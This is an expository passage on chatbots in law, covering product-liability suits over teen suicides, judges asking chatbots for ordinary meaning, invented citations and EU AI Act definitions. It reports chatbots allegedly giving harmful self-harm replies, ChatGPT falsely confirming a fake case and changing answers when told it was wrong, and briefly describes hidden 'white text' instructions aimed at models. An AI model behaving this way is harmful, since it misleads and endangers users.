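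Conway applied a similar division to software. Some of Garcia's allegations concerned what the characters had written about sex and suicide. Others concerned the app's design: that it did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human mannerisms such as stuttering and "Uhm". Conway held that Character.AI is a product insofar as the claims arise from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". She followed a Florida ruling that had treated the ride service Lyft's app as a product after a Lyft driver hit somebody.

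Goldman calls this division nonsensical. He argues that an app's design is part of its developer's expression, and that nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does. The objection is persuasive for mannerisms such as "Uhm", which are part of the text. It is much weaker for age checks, because one can tell whether an app asks for a user's age without reading any conversation. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online. A month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites, so that argument no longer holds in general.

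Product liability does not require that anyone designed the sentence that did the harm, though a developer might object that the software drew it from a probability distribution. A car with weak brakes is defective even though the carmaker did not design any particular crash. The corresponding question for a chatbot is how often it produces harmful replies in the situations where it will be used, and whether a different design would have made them rarer.

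#### A warning about parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* also appears in Conway's order, as evidence of what Google knew. Garcia alleged that Google employees had warned in 2021 that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. The passage containing this allegation quotes the paper on how readily people read fluent text as the words of someone accountable for them. Conway used the allegation to support the claim that the characters' human manner was a defect, because Sewell had done what the warning predicted. She also used it to support the claim that Google actually knew the product was dangerous when it supplied the company with computing services.

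Read this way, the paper predicts how people will react to a system that sounds human, and that prediction can be true whether or not the system understands anything. Goldman points out that the inference about Google's knowledge was based only on allegations, and that evidence of later safety work by either company might have rebutted it.

#### Foreseeability

For her negligence claim, Garcia also had to show that the company owed her son a duty of care. She argued that it had a special relationship with him, like a hospital's with a patient in its custody, but Conway found no authority for this. Florida law also requires anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm, and who can control that risk, to reduce it or take precautions. Conway held that releasing Character.AI had created such a risk.

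Foreseeability concerns the kind of harm rather than its details. A company with a loose stair carpet in its lobby can foresee that someone will fall, even if it does not know who or when. Similarly, an AI developer may be able to foresee that some vulnerable users will receive dangerous replies, even if it cannot predict any particular reply.

#### The settlement

No jury heard these arguments. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed "in principle" to settle. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement covered the founders and Google as well as the company, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement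 or reopen the case. Conway's order is thus a preliminary decision by one trial judge, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on the model GPT-4o. They accuse the company of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Their amended complaint describes meetings, deadlines, test results and successive versions of OpenAI's rules for the model. These are only allegations, but they show how far these lawsuits have moved from arguments about word statistics.

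| Date | OpenAI's rules on self-harm, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | Treat the subject under "Take extra care in risky situations" and not as disallowed content; never encourage or enable self-harm |

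The Raines argue that OpenAI made these changes to keep users engaged. They rely on both of California's tests for a design defect. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if the design's risks outweigh its benefits, and the manufacturer has to prove that they do not once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury.

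Claimants usually argue under the second test that the manufacturer could have used a safer alternative. The Raines argue that OpenAI already had one, because ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted material outright. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing then ended the conversation or alerted anyone.

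The Raines' lawyers also alleged that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with single questions, which they inferred from its documentation for the later model GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on these for handling requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. A small failure rate per message can add up over a long conversation. If a model responds safely to 99.9% of messages about self-harm, and each response is independent of the others, the chance that it responds safely to all of 300 such messages is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. If so, the failures would not be independent and the true figure could be lower.

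Some of the complaint's inferences need more support. It alleges that the 2022 rules required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide, but the text it quotes covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The later rules also included an instruction to direct people to help. Staying in a conversation with someone in distress may be safer than a flat refusal, and a jury would need evidence from clinicians to decide whether it is.

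In their complaint, the Raines also treat the Model Spec as if it were code, alleging that OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT by revising it. A revision changes the model's behaviour only if OpenAI then trains the model on the new text or adds it to the model's instructions. The Raines show that some of ChatGPT's replies followed the pattern of the new rules, but they must still establish when and how OpenAI applied those rules to the system Adam used. An accurate account of post-training would help them do this far more than a description of pretraining.

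#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and attributed it to causes including Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use". TechSpot reports that the company pointed to its terms of service, which forbid asking for advice about self-harm and warn against relying on the output as the only source of truth. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

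Even if OpenAI prohibited this use, the claim that it was unforeseeable is hard to believe, because the company had had written rules for conversations about suicide since 2022. The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, but their significance depends on what else the product wrote. They could show that the safeguards worked most of the time, or that the warning signs were plain and the product continued anyway. The full chat logs are needed to tell which.

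### Violence, stalking and Florida's lawsuit

Later lawsuits follow the same pattern. *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), which a mother filed in June 2026 after her child's death, lists the same seven causes of action as the Raines' complaint. Families filed enough of these cases in California that the state's courts considered coordinating them. The proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), is named after the legal category in dispute.

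In *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman who feared an ex-boyfriend's threats added a claim for negligent entrustment, which applies to people who give something dangerous, typically a car, to someone they know or should know will misuse it. The claim requires knowledge about the user, so the evidence is in account records and complaints to the company. OpenAI said it suspended the man's account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over the chat logs.

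OpenAI's defence is strongest where a third party committed the violence. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company responded to a lawsuit over the attack by saying it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

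In April 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, ruled that a similar case pending in state court was not enough reason to dismiss or pause a lawsuit over a murder and suicide, Courthouse News reported. His ruling and the order in the stalking case both let claims go forward without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its output is speech.

#### The attorneys general

State attorneys general can sue companies on behalf of the public. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims for product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. By mid-June, a coalition of attorneys general was investigating the company.

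The Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026) makes the opposite mistake from "just next-token prediction" in its technical account. It states that ChatGPT's training "initially consisted of supervised learning and reinforced learning from human trainers", which describes post-training and omits pretraining, the much larger first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token. It mentions linguistic patterns later, in a passage about how OpenAI collects users' conversations. The mistake does little harm to the state's case, because its deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public.

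The complaint cites advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm or manage someone's health, and contrasts them with evidence that it makes mistakes. The state objects that these advertisements do not disclose that the answers can be false. Warnings on the user's screen helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim in *Walters*, but such warnings are less help against a claim that its advertising led people to trust the answers.

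### Whose knowledge counts?

Some legal claims depend on what a person knew or intended. This is a problem when the claim is about a chatbot's reply, because no employee reads the reply before the user does. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered a simpler version of this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020).

In April 2017 a technical failure left the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine with almost no orders. The trading firm B2C2 used software that normally set its prices from market data. Without enough data, the program used a price its programmer had entered in advance, 10 bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's system then automatically bought ether at roughly that price on behalf of other customers. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and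 B2C2 had known it.

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority held that for a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, a court should look at what the programmer knew and intended from the writing of the program until the contract was made. B2C2's programmer had chosen the price as a safeguard, not to exploit a mistake, so the trades were valid contracts. Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. In his view, the court should have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning the facts, and such a trader would have seen an obvious error.

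The important difference between the program in *Quoine* and a chatbot is that the programmer in *Quoine* had typed the disputed price himself. An AI developer chooses an objective, training texts and rules of conduct, and learns about the output by testing. This can be true even when the software is deterministic. Software that always picks a language model's most probable token is deterministic, at least in principle, but its developers still cannot tell what it will write without running it.

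How the rule applies to a chatbot therefore depends on what the developer must have known. If the developer must have known the exact sentence the chatbot would produce, no company could ever be at fault, because nobody knows that in advance. If it is enough to have known of a tendency, such as giving in to dangerous requests late in a long conversation, test results, internal warnings and incident reports can prove knowledge. The second reading is closer to the reasoning in *Quoine*, where the programmer did not foresee the specific trades and the court asked what kind of situation he had prepared for. Since the majority counted knowledge up to the moment of contract, the same approach would include what a developer learned after release.

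It also suggests how to treat the flags on Adam Raine's messages. Perhaps no employee saw them, but somebody at OpenAI built or installed the software to detect people at risk, and somebody decided what should happen when it detected one. A court could ask what those people expected.

*Quoine* concerned mistake in contract law and does not bind American courts. A rule limited to actual knowledge would also reward developers for not testing. Negligence avoids this problem because it depends on what a careful company would have known, and a strict liability claim for defective design does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause.

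### Bills that make AI a product

Legislators can write into law whether a chatbot is a product, a question Conway had to work out from cases about games and ride services. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn or breach of an express warranty. The US attorney general and the states could also sue. Companies that deploy somebody else's system could be liable if they substantially modify or misuse it, and developers could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights.

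The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee. The bill lapses if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins. Even if it became law, companies could raise the First Amendment, because Congress cannot remove constitutional protection from speech by calling it a product. A court would then have to separate design from expression, as Conway did.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the damage it covers includes medically recognised psychological harm. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can rebut that presumption with evidence of how it designed and tested the system.

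## Judges as users: ordinary meaning and guidance to the courts

Some judges have started to consult chatbots themselves. In 2024 an American appeals judge proposed using them to find out what disputed words mean, reasoning that a model trained to predict what people write should reflect how people use words. In the disputes over copyright, defamation and speech, lawyers mostly cited the training objective to show what a model cannot do, but this judge cited it as a reason to trust the model. The official guidance for judges in England and Wales describes the mechanism similarly but treats it as a reason for caution.

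### The ordinary-meaning rule

Courts often have to decide whether a word in a statute or contract covers a situation that the text does not mention. Under the ordinary-meaning rule, a judge reads the word as an ordinary reader would, unless the context shows that it has a technical sense. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, give the classic example of a sign that reads "no vehicles in the park". The sign plainly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes ambulances and baby strollers. A dictionary definition of a vehicle as a means of carrying something would cover strollers, although few people would call a stroller a vehicle.

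The rule matters most to textualists, who hold that judges should follow what the text would communicate to such a reader. Most textualists regard this as partly an empirical question, according to *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). Textualists have traditionally relied on dictionaries and rules of thumb about grammar, and more recently on searchable collections of text and on surveys. At a hearing in *Facebook v. Duguid*, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. Each of these tools leaves a judge some room to choose a convenient answer, for instance by citing whichever dictionary supports it.

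### Newsom's two experiments

James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline for a family, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap around the pit. A girl was hurt on it, and Snell's insurer refused to pay because it said the work was not the "landscaping" his policy covered. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ruled for the insurer without having to define the word, because Snell had stated in his application that he did not build or install playground equipment.

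Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote separately about the meaning of "landscaping". He had found no clear criterion in several dictionaries, so he asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" Its answer was that landscaping means altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes. He then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and the answer was yes. Google's Bard gave a similar definition, but its answer about the trampoline was more equivocal. Newsom had first thought the idea of using language models to find ordinary meaning ludicrous, but now called himself "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

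*United States v. Deleon*, decided that September, concerned a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier but never touched him. The federal sentencing guidelines prescribe a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" anyone. Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, and then asked Claude twice. Claude's two answers differed, which worried him, so he put the question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, opening a new chat each time. The 30 answers varied in wording and structure, but nearly all referred to physical force, physical means or a barrier, and the rest implied something similar. This favoured the robber, but the court upheld the longer sentence because its precedents required it, and Newsom concurred. The chatbots did not change the outcome of either case.

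### From training text to an answer

Newsom considered the training data the best reason to take the models seriously. He noted that it ranges from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, and inferred that models can offer "useful statistical predictions" about how ordinary people use words. The inference assumes that ordinary meaning is a fact about usage, that the training text fairly represents that usage, and that a chatbot's answer to a question about a word reflects what the model learned from that text.

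The training text is vast, but nobody selected it to represent ordinary speakers, and some of it is computer code or the output of earlier models. Newsom acknowledged that it contains no offline speech and that people without internet access contribute less to it. The legal scholar Thomas Lee and the linguist Jesse Egbert, whom Waldon and colleagues cite, add that outsiders know almost nothing about what the companies chose to include.

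Post-training adds text that is even less like everyday speech. Waldon and colleagues looked at two public datasets of the kind developers use for post-training. In one, an example answer paraphrased "what we have expected" as "what we have accustomed". In the other, a language model had listed "Ring, Wing, King, and Stung" as rhymes for "flung", and human raters scored this 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness. These are a few bad entries from two datasets, as Waldon and colleagues acknowledge, and they do not show that post-training distorts a model's answers about meaning. Waldon and colleagues also cite the law professor Jonathan Choi, who compared models before and after post-training and found that the effect depended on the question and the model.

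The weakest assumption is that a chatbot's answer about what a word means reflects how people use the word. A chatbot's training text includes dictionaries, textbooks and forum posts arguing about words. Its answer about what "landscaping" means can draw on these statements about language rather than on the millions of sentences in which people used the word. Waldon and colleagues cite experiments by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, who found that models generally give a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied", but may give an answer that contradicts this when asked whether the sentence is good English. A model's answers about usage can therefore differ from what it has learned about usage.

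If a judge trusts a language model because it was trained to predict the next token, the judge should look at its probabilities instead of asking it a question. The judge could measure how probable "landscaping" is after "The crew sank a trampoline into the lawn and sent a bill for", then do the same with a sentence about planting shrubs. But a low probability would not settle the case either. Writers rarely call a penguin "a bird", because "penguin" tells the reader more, but a penguin is still a bird. In *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, Gries (2026) proposes a related method that uses embedding models, which represent words as vectors based on their use. He prefers them to chatbots partly because others can replicate the results.

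### How much the wording matters

Lee and Egbert put Newsom's trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times. It answered yes 68 times, said 18 times that the work could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and said 14 times that it could be if certain conditions were met. A judge who asked once would have had about a one in three chance of getting a qualified answer. When they told ChatGPT that it was wrong, it changed its answer, and it gave the new answer again when they repeated the original question.

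No judge would report such a conversation in an opinion, so Waldon and colleagues tested whether innocent-looking changes have a similar effect. They used Ministral 8B, a small model with public weights, and fixed the settings so that others could reproduce the output. The model's answer to Newsom's question was that installing a trampoline is a landscaping project. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the answer was that this is not typically considered landscaping. They call the addition neutral, which seems generous, since it invites a negative answer. Their second test is less convincing. When asked what kinds of meanings people associate with "physically restrained", the model listed six, one of them emotional, and Waldon and colleagues say this contradicts its earlier answer. But the new answer also began by defining restraint as being held back "by physical means". They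 present both tests, with a single output for each question, as a demonstration that manipulation is possible.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment. They used 138 short scenarios about insurance claims from an earlier study, in which about 30 American English speakers per scenario had decided whether the policy covered the loss. They gave each scenario to 15 models in nine forms. In some, they asked whether the person was covered, ending the question with "yes or no" or "no or yes". In others, they asked whether the person was *not* covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or which of two options was right. A model that understood the policy in one way should have reached the same conclusion every time.

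Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same conclusion in all nine forms of the question, and coin tosses would have produced about eight. But the models differed widely. Several small ones gave nearly the same answer whatever the scenario, and a model that answers yes to both "is John covered?" and "is John not covered?" contradicts itself. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, reached the same conclusion in at least eight of the nine forms for 68 of the 138 scenarios, compared with about five for coin tosses. The forms also included double negatives, which confuse people too, and the human participants had answered only one form of the question, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been.

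The comparison with the human answers is more useful to a judge. Purushothama and colleagues used R² to measure how well a model's probabilities for "covered" and "not covered" tracked the share of people who thought the loss was covered. R² is 0 if the model's probabilities explain none of the variation in the human answers and 1 if they explain all of it.

| Model | R² after pretraining only | R² after instruction tuning |
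|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Llama 8B | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3B | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Llama 1B | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Each figure is for the form of the question on which that model did best. GPT-4, which had gone through further post-training, reached 0.60. With a cut-off chosen to fit the human data, its probabilities matched the majority of people in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". But it was badly wrong in one scenario, where a sculptor whose policy covers an escape of water fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 gave coverage a high probability.

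Purushothama and colleagues chose mostly lightly trained models to test the claim that pretraining on a huge amount of text is enough. Their results are good evidence that it is not. They are also evidence against the criticism that post-training makes a model a worse guide to ordinary speech, since the post-trained versions usually matched people better. Developers' example answers may not resemble everyday language, but training on them seems to help a model apply what it has learned to a question. All of these models are now old, and larger ones did better, so the figures are a poor basis for estimating how closely a current model would match people.

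### The defenders' replies

Newsom came to see the varying answers in *Deleon* as an advantage. As Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) explains, he reasoned that ordinary people would also phrase their answers differently, and that what matters is the common core. Harmless differences in wording should not trouble a judge, but the spread of ten answers from one model, unlike that of answers from ten people, depends partly on the temperature setting. At a temperature of zero, all ten would in principle be identical, which would not show that English speakers agree. Newsom also suggests asking a model how confident it is, but the reply is more generated text and may not match the model's probabilities.

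Other defenders argue that a chatbot only has to be better than the alternatives. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman call the method "generative interpretation" and have applied it to contracts. *Judge AI* (2026) reports their finding that models can help quantify how ambiguous a term is. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams asked GPT what share of the public would regard various objects as vehicles. Pruss and Allen report that such estimates correlated significantly with a survey of 2,800 English speakers. This is the right kind of test because it compares a model with people instead of inferring its accuracy from its training. But the survey appeared in 2020, so the models may have seen its results in training. A judge would also need similar evidence for words that nobody has surveyed.

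Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, reply that a method must be repeatable and must measure the right thing. Asking thousands of breakfast-cereal buyers for the surface temperature of the sun would give a stable average, but it would measure their beliefs, not the sun's temperature. A chatbot could likewise define a word consistently without reflecting how speakers understand it.

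Pruss and Allen grant for the sake of argument that a model could match public opinion closely. They still object, because deciding whether a rule about vehicles applies to an ambulance requires a judgment about the rule's purpose, and a poll cannot give a judge the authority to make that judgment. This is an objection to textualism in general, and a textualist who already trusts dictionaries will not find it decisive. Coan and Surden (2025) make the related point that confident, neutral-sounding output can conceal value choices from any judge, textualist or not.

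Newsom returned to the idea in a 2026 article with his chief law clerk, Alana Frederick. The article distinguishes the abstract "meaning" of words from people's "understanding" of them in context, and argues that language models may offer insight into that understanding. He also wrote in *Snell* that the models are best used to show how people understand a word, as a dictionary does, and not to apply the word to particular facts, although his own question about the trampoline asked for such an application.

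### A dog in a hot car

In February 2025 the District of Columbia Court of Appeals decided *Ross v. United States* (Shanker, Howard and Deahl, 2025), about a woman convicted after leaving her dog in a car on a hot day. The three judges wrote separate opinions. The majority found too little evidence that the dog had been at risk. Judge Joshua Deahl, who regarded the danger as common knowledge, dissented and consulted ChatGPT. He asked whether one could say "beyond a reasonable doubt" that an hour and 20 minutes in a car in 98-degree heat (37°C) would be likely to harm a dog. According to Greenberg Traurig's *DC Court of Appeals Weighs In on Use of Large Language Models*, it answered, "Yes, beyond a reasonable doubt". ChatGPT gave a more guarded answer when asked whether a car was worth more than $1,000, a question modelled on an older case.

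Lawfare reports that Judge Vijay Shanker, writing for the court, rejected ChatGPT as a reliable guide to common knowledge. Judge John Howard was more optimistic about courts using such tools, provided they address security and privacy. The training text could be better evidence here than in *Snell*, because a warning that appears on thousands of websites is probably widely known. But it is evidence only that people know hot cars are dangerous. The phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" states a legal conclusion, and it came from Deahl's question.

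Scher (2026) argues that a judge who relies on a chatbot may also break the rule against ex parte communication, which bars judges from discussing a case with outsiders in the parties' absence. Whether or not the rule covers software, the parties have a legitimate interest in seeing the judge's questions and testing different ones. Newsom published his prompts, but others can only roughly check his results because companies change their models and hidden instructions. Waldon and colleagues therefore recommend using models with public weights and keeping a full record of the settings. They want judges to use chatbots to find arguments they had overlooked, not as evidence of meaning.

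### What judges elsewhere are told

The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance on AI in December 2023 and revised it in April and October 2025. According to the guidance, public chatbots generate what the model predicts to be "the most likely combination of words", which is not necessarily the most accurate answer, and do not draw their answers from authoritative databases. This description repeats the small error in Judge Stein's description of ChatGPT, but the warning about accuracy is sound because the training loss does not measure whether text is true.

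Newsom and the English judiciary can both be right, because the words people are most likely to use are evidence of ordinary usage but poor evidence of what a court decided in a particular case. The guidance therefore advises against using chatbots for legal research or legal analysis. It accepts their use for summarising text and for administrative work, and suggests that chatbots may remind judges of material they would recognise as correct. Lord Justice Birss had used ChatGPT this way in 2023, when he asked it to summarise an area of law he already knew and put the summary in a judgment.

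The Supreme Court of New South Wales describes generative AI in similar terms, as software that produces new content from patterns in its training material, but its rules are much stricter. Under its guidelines, in force since February 2025, judges should not use generative AI to formulate reasons for judgment, to analyse evidence in preparing those reasons, or even to proofread a draft. The stricter rules reflect a view about which tasks a judge must do personally, since the description of the technology cannot explain the difference. That view would be just as coherent if chatbots never made mistakes.

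### Invented citations

Judges usually encounter the same explanation when lawyers have cited cases that do not exist. In the first well-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer who thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine asked it whether one of the cases it had supplied was real, and it answered yes. The court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Advocate Magazine's *AI in the courts* notes that lawyers kept making the mistake and that penalties began to rise, although a California criminal defence lawyer paid only $1,500 in January 2025.

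The High Court in London heard two such cases together in June 2025, in *Ayinde v Haringey*. In one of them, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court quoted a warning from the solicitors' regulator that language models work by anticipating which text should follow the input and have no concept of reality. The court added that freely available chatbots cannot do reliable legal research.

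This explains how a false citation can look genuine, but the lawyers' duty does not depend on it. The barrister in the other case denied using AI to find five non-existent authorities. The court reasoned that she had either invented citations deliberately or used AI and not told the truth about it, and that either would justify contempt proceedings. It referred her to her regulator instead. American federal rules similarly require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a filing, whether the citation came from a chatbot, a trainee or an old textbook. The explanation mainly limits the excuses lawyers can offer, because a lawyer who has read it can no longer claim to have mistaken a chatbot for a database.

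### Tools that search and cite

The statement that chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases fairly described ChatGPT in early 2023. Many products now search the web or a legal database and generate an answer from what they find. English judges have one such product on their devices, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which can search the web and link to its sources. When the model's input includes retrieved text, a description of its training is much less useful for predicting whether the answer will be accurate.

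The Colorado Lawyer article describes a small test of this that has run for nearly three years. Its author regularly asks chatbots about Wilderness Frisbee, a game for which he believes only one published source exists. The chatbots invented more and more about it until June 2026, when three leading models suddenly gave accurate and consistent answers. Better use of search is a likely reason, though he did not establish the cause.

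Answers from AI tools that search for sources still need checking. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, found that commercial legal research tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Some of these errors are harder to spot than an invented case, because the cited case exists but does not support the statement. In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI to draft orders that the judges later withdrew because of errors. Neals's intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate's clerk had used Perplexity, a search tool that cites its sources.

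Most of the English advice therefore still applies despite the change in technology. It tells judges to check what they rely on, take personal responsibility for their decisions and keep confidential material out of public chatbots. None of this depends on how a model picks its words. The guidance also warns of "white text", instructions that a party hides in a document so that a model reads them but a person doesn't see them. This risk comes from the model's input and grows as tools retrieve more documents. Only the advice against using models for legal research relies heavily on the next-token description. For a tool that retrieves judgments, a court would have to base that advice on tests of the tool and repeat the tests when the product changes.

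## Legislation: how statutes define AI and declare it not sentient

Judge Stein's slightly inaccurate description of ChatGPT had no effect on his ruling. A description in a statute can matter much more, because a law's definitions determine which systems it covers. Some definitions refer to how developers build a system and others to what it can do. Several American states have passed or considered laws stating that an AI system is not a person or a conscious being.

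### "Infers" in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The definition applies whether or not the system adapts after deployment.

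The word "infers" separates AI from software that only follows rules people wrote. A payroll program that deducts 20% from every salary does not infer anything. A spam filter does if it learned from labelled emails which features indicate spam. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the word as referring mainly to how a system acquires its method while it is being built, rather than to how it behaves in use.

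The same guidelines exclude some simple tools, including a few that use machine learning. Examples are software that sorts a database, a chess program that evaluates positions with hand-written rules, and a forecast that uses last week's average temperature as its prediction for tomorrow. The Commission excludes simple predictors because a basic statistical rule can match their performance.

A company therefore can't take its chatbot outside the Act by calling it statistics, since no basic statistical rule performs like a chatbot. The chatbot is likely to be an AI system in law. Claude Shannon's method of opening random books to find the next word also predicts the next word, but it would arguably fall outside the definition even if a computer carried it out.

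Between these extremes, the exclusions are harder to justify. The guidelines mention linear and logistic regression, both statistical methods, among the techniques that can fall outside the definition. Banks have used logistic regression for decades to estimate whether borrowers will repay, and the Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A wrongly rejected applicant suffers the same harm whichever method the bank used, yet a bank that used logistic regression could argue that the Act does not apply to it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

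### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Act's definition, which requires a model to display "significant generality" and to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The definition also mentions training with a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself, such as the next token in a document.

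This phrase is about as close as the Act comes to mentioning next-token prediction. The words "including where" introduce it as an example, so a model that became equally general through another kind of training would also qualify.

Generality is hard to measure, so in July 2025 the Commission proposed treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with that much computation only to play chess or forecast the weather would normally not qualify, because it lacks generality.

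A higher threshold, 10²⁵ operations, creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider then has additional safety duties. A common estimate of the computation used in training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the threshold, although this is the model from which researchers extracted almost an entire Harry Potter novel. The version with 405 billion parameters comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ and is above it. The threshold was not intended to detect memorisation, but the example shows how little the size of a training run reveals about a particular behaviour.

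| Element of the EU rules | What it looks at |
|---|---|
| "Infers" how to generate outputs | Mainly how developers built the system |
| Outputs that can influence an environment | Behaviour |
| Self-supervision at scale | Training, but only as an example |
| Generality and competence at many tasks | Behaviour |
| 10²³ operations | Training, as a proxy for generality |
| 10²⁵ operations | Training, as a proxy for capability |
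| High-impact capabilities | Behaviour, relative to the most advanced models |

A provider can challenge the 10²⁵ presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model after considering its test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of its users. The Act therefore uses training compute as a simple first approximation of its standard, which is how the model behaves.

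The approximation may get worse because the Act counts the computation used for pretraining and post-training, but not the computation a model uses when it answers questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified computation at that stage as a growing source of improvement.

In May 2026 the EU's institutions reached political agreement on amendments that simplify parts of the Act, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). The Commission's original proposal would have postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model unchanged.

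### Two kinds of prediction

American legislators often use one definition of AI for two different technologies. Wang and colleagues distinguish general-purpose models from task-specific systems, which developers build to predict a particular outcome. A credit-scoring system, for example, learns from the repayment records of past borrowers to estimate whether a new applicant will repay. A language model predicts text, so if it gives "approved" a probability of 0.7 as the next word after a loan application, that does not mean the applicant has a 70% chance of repaying.

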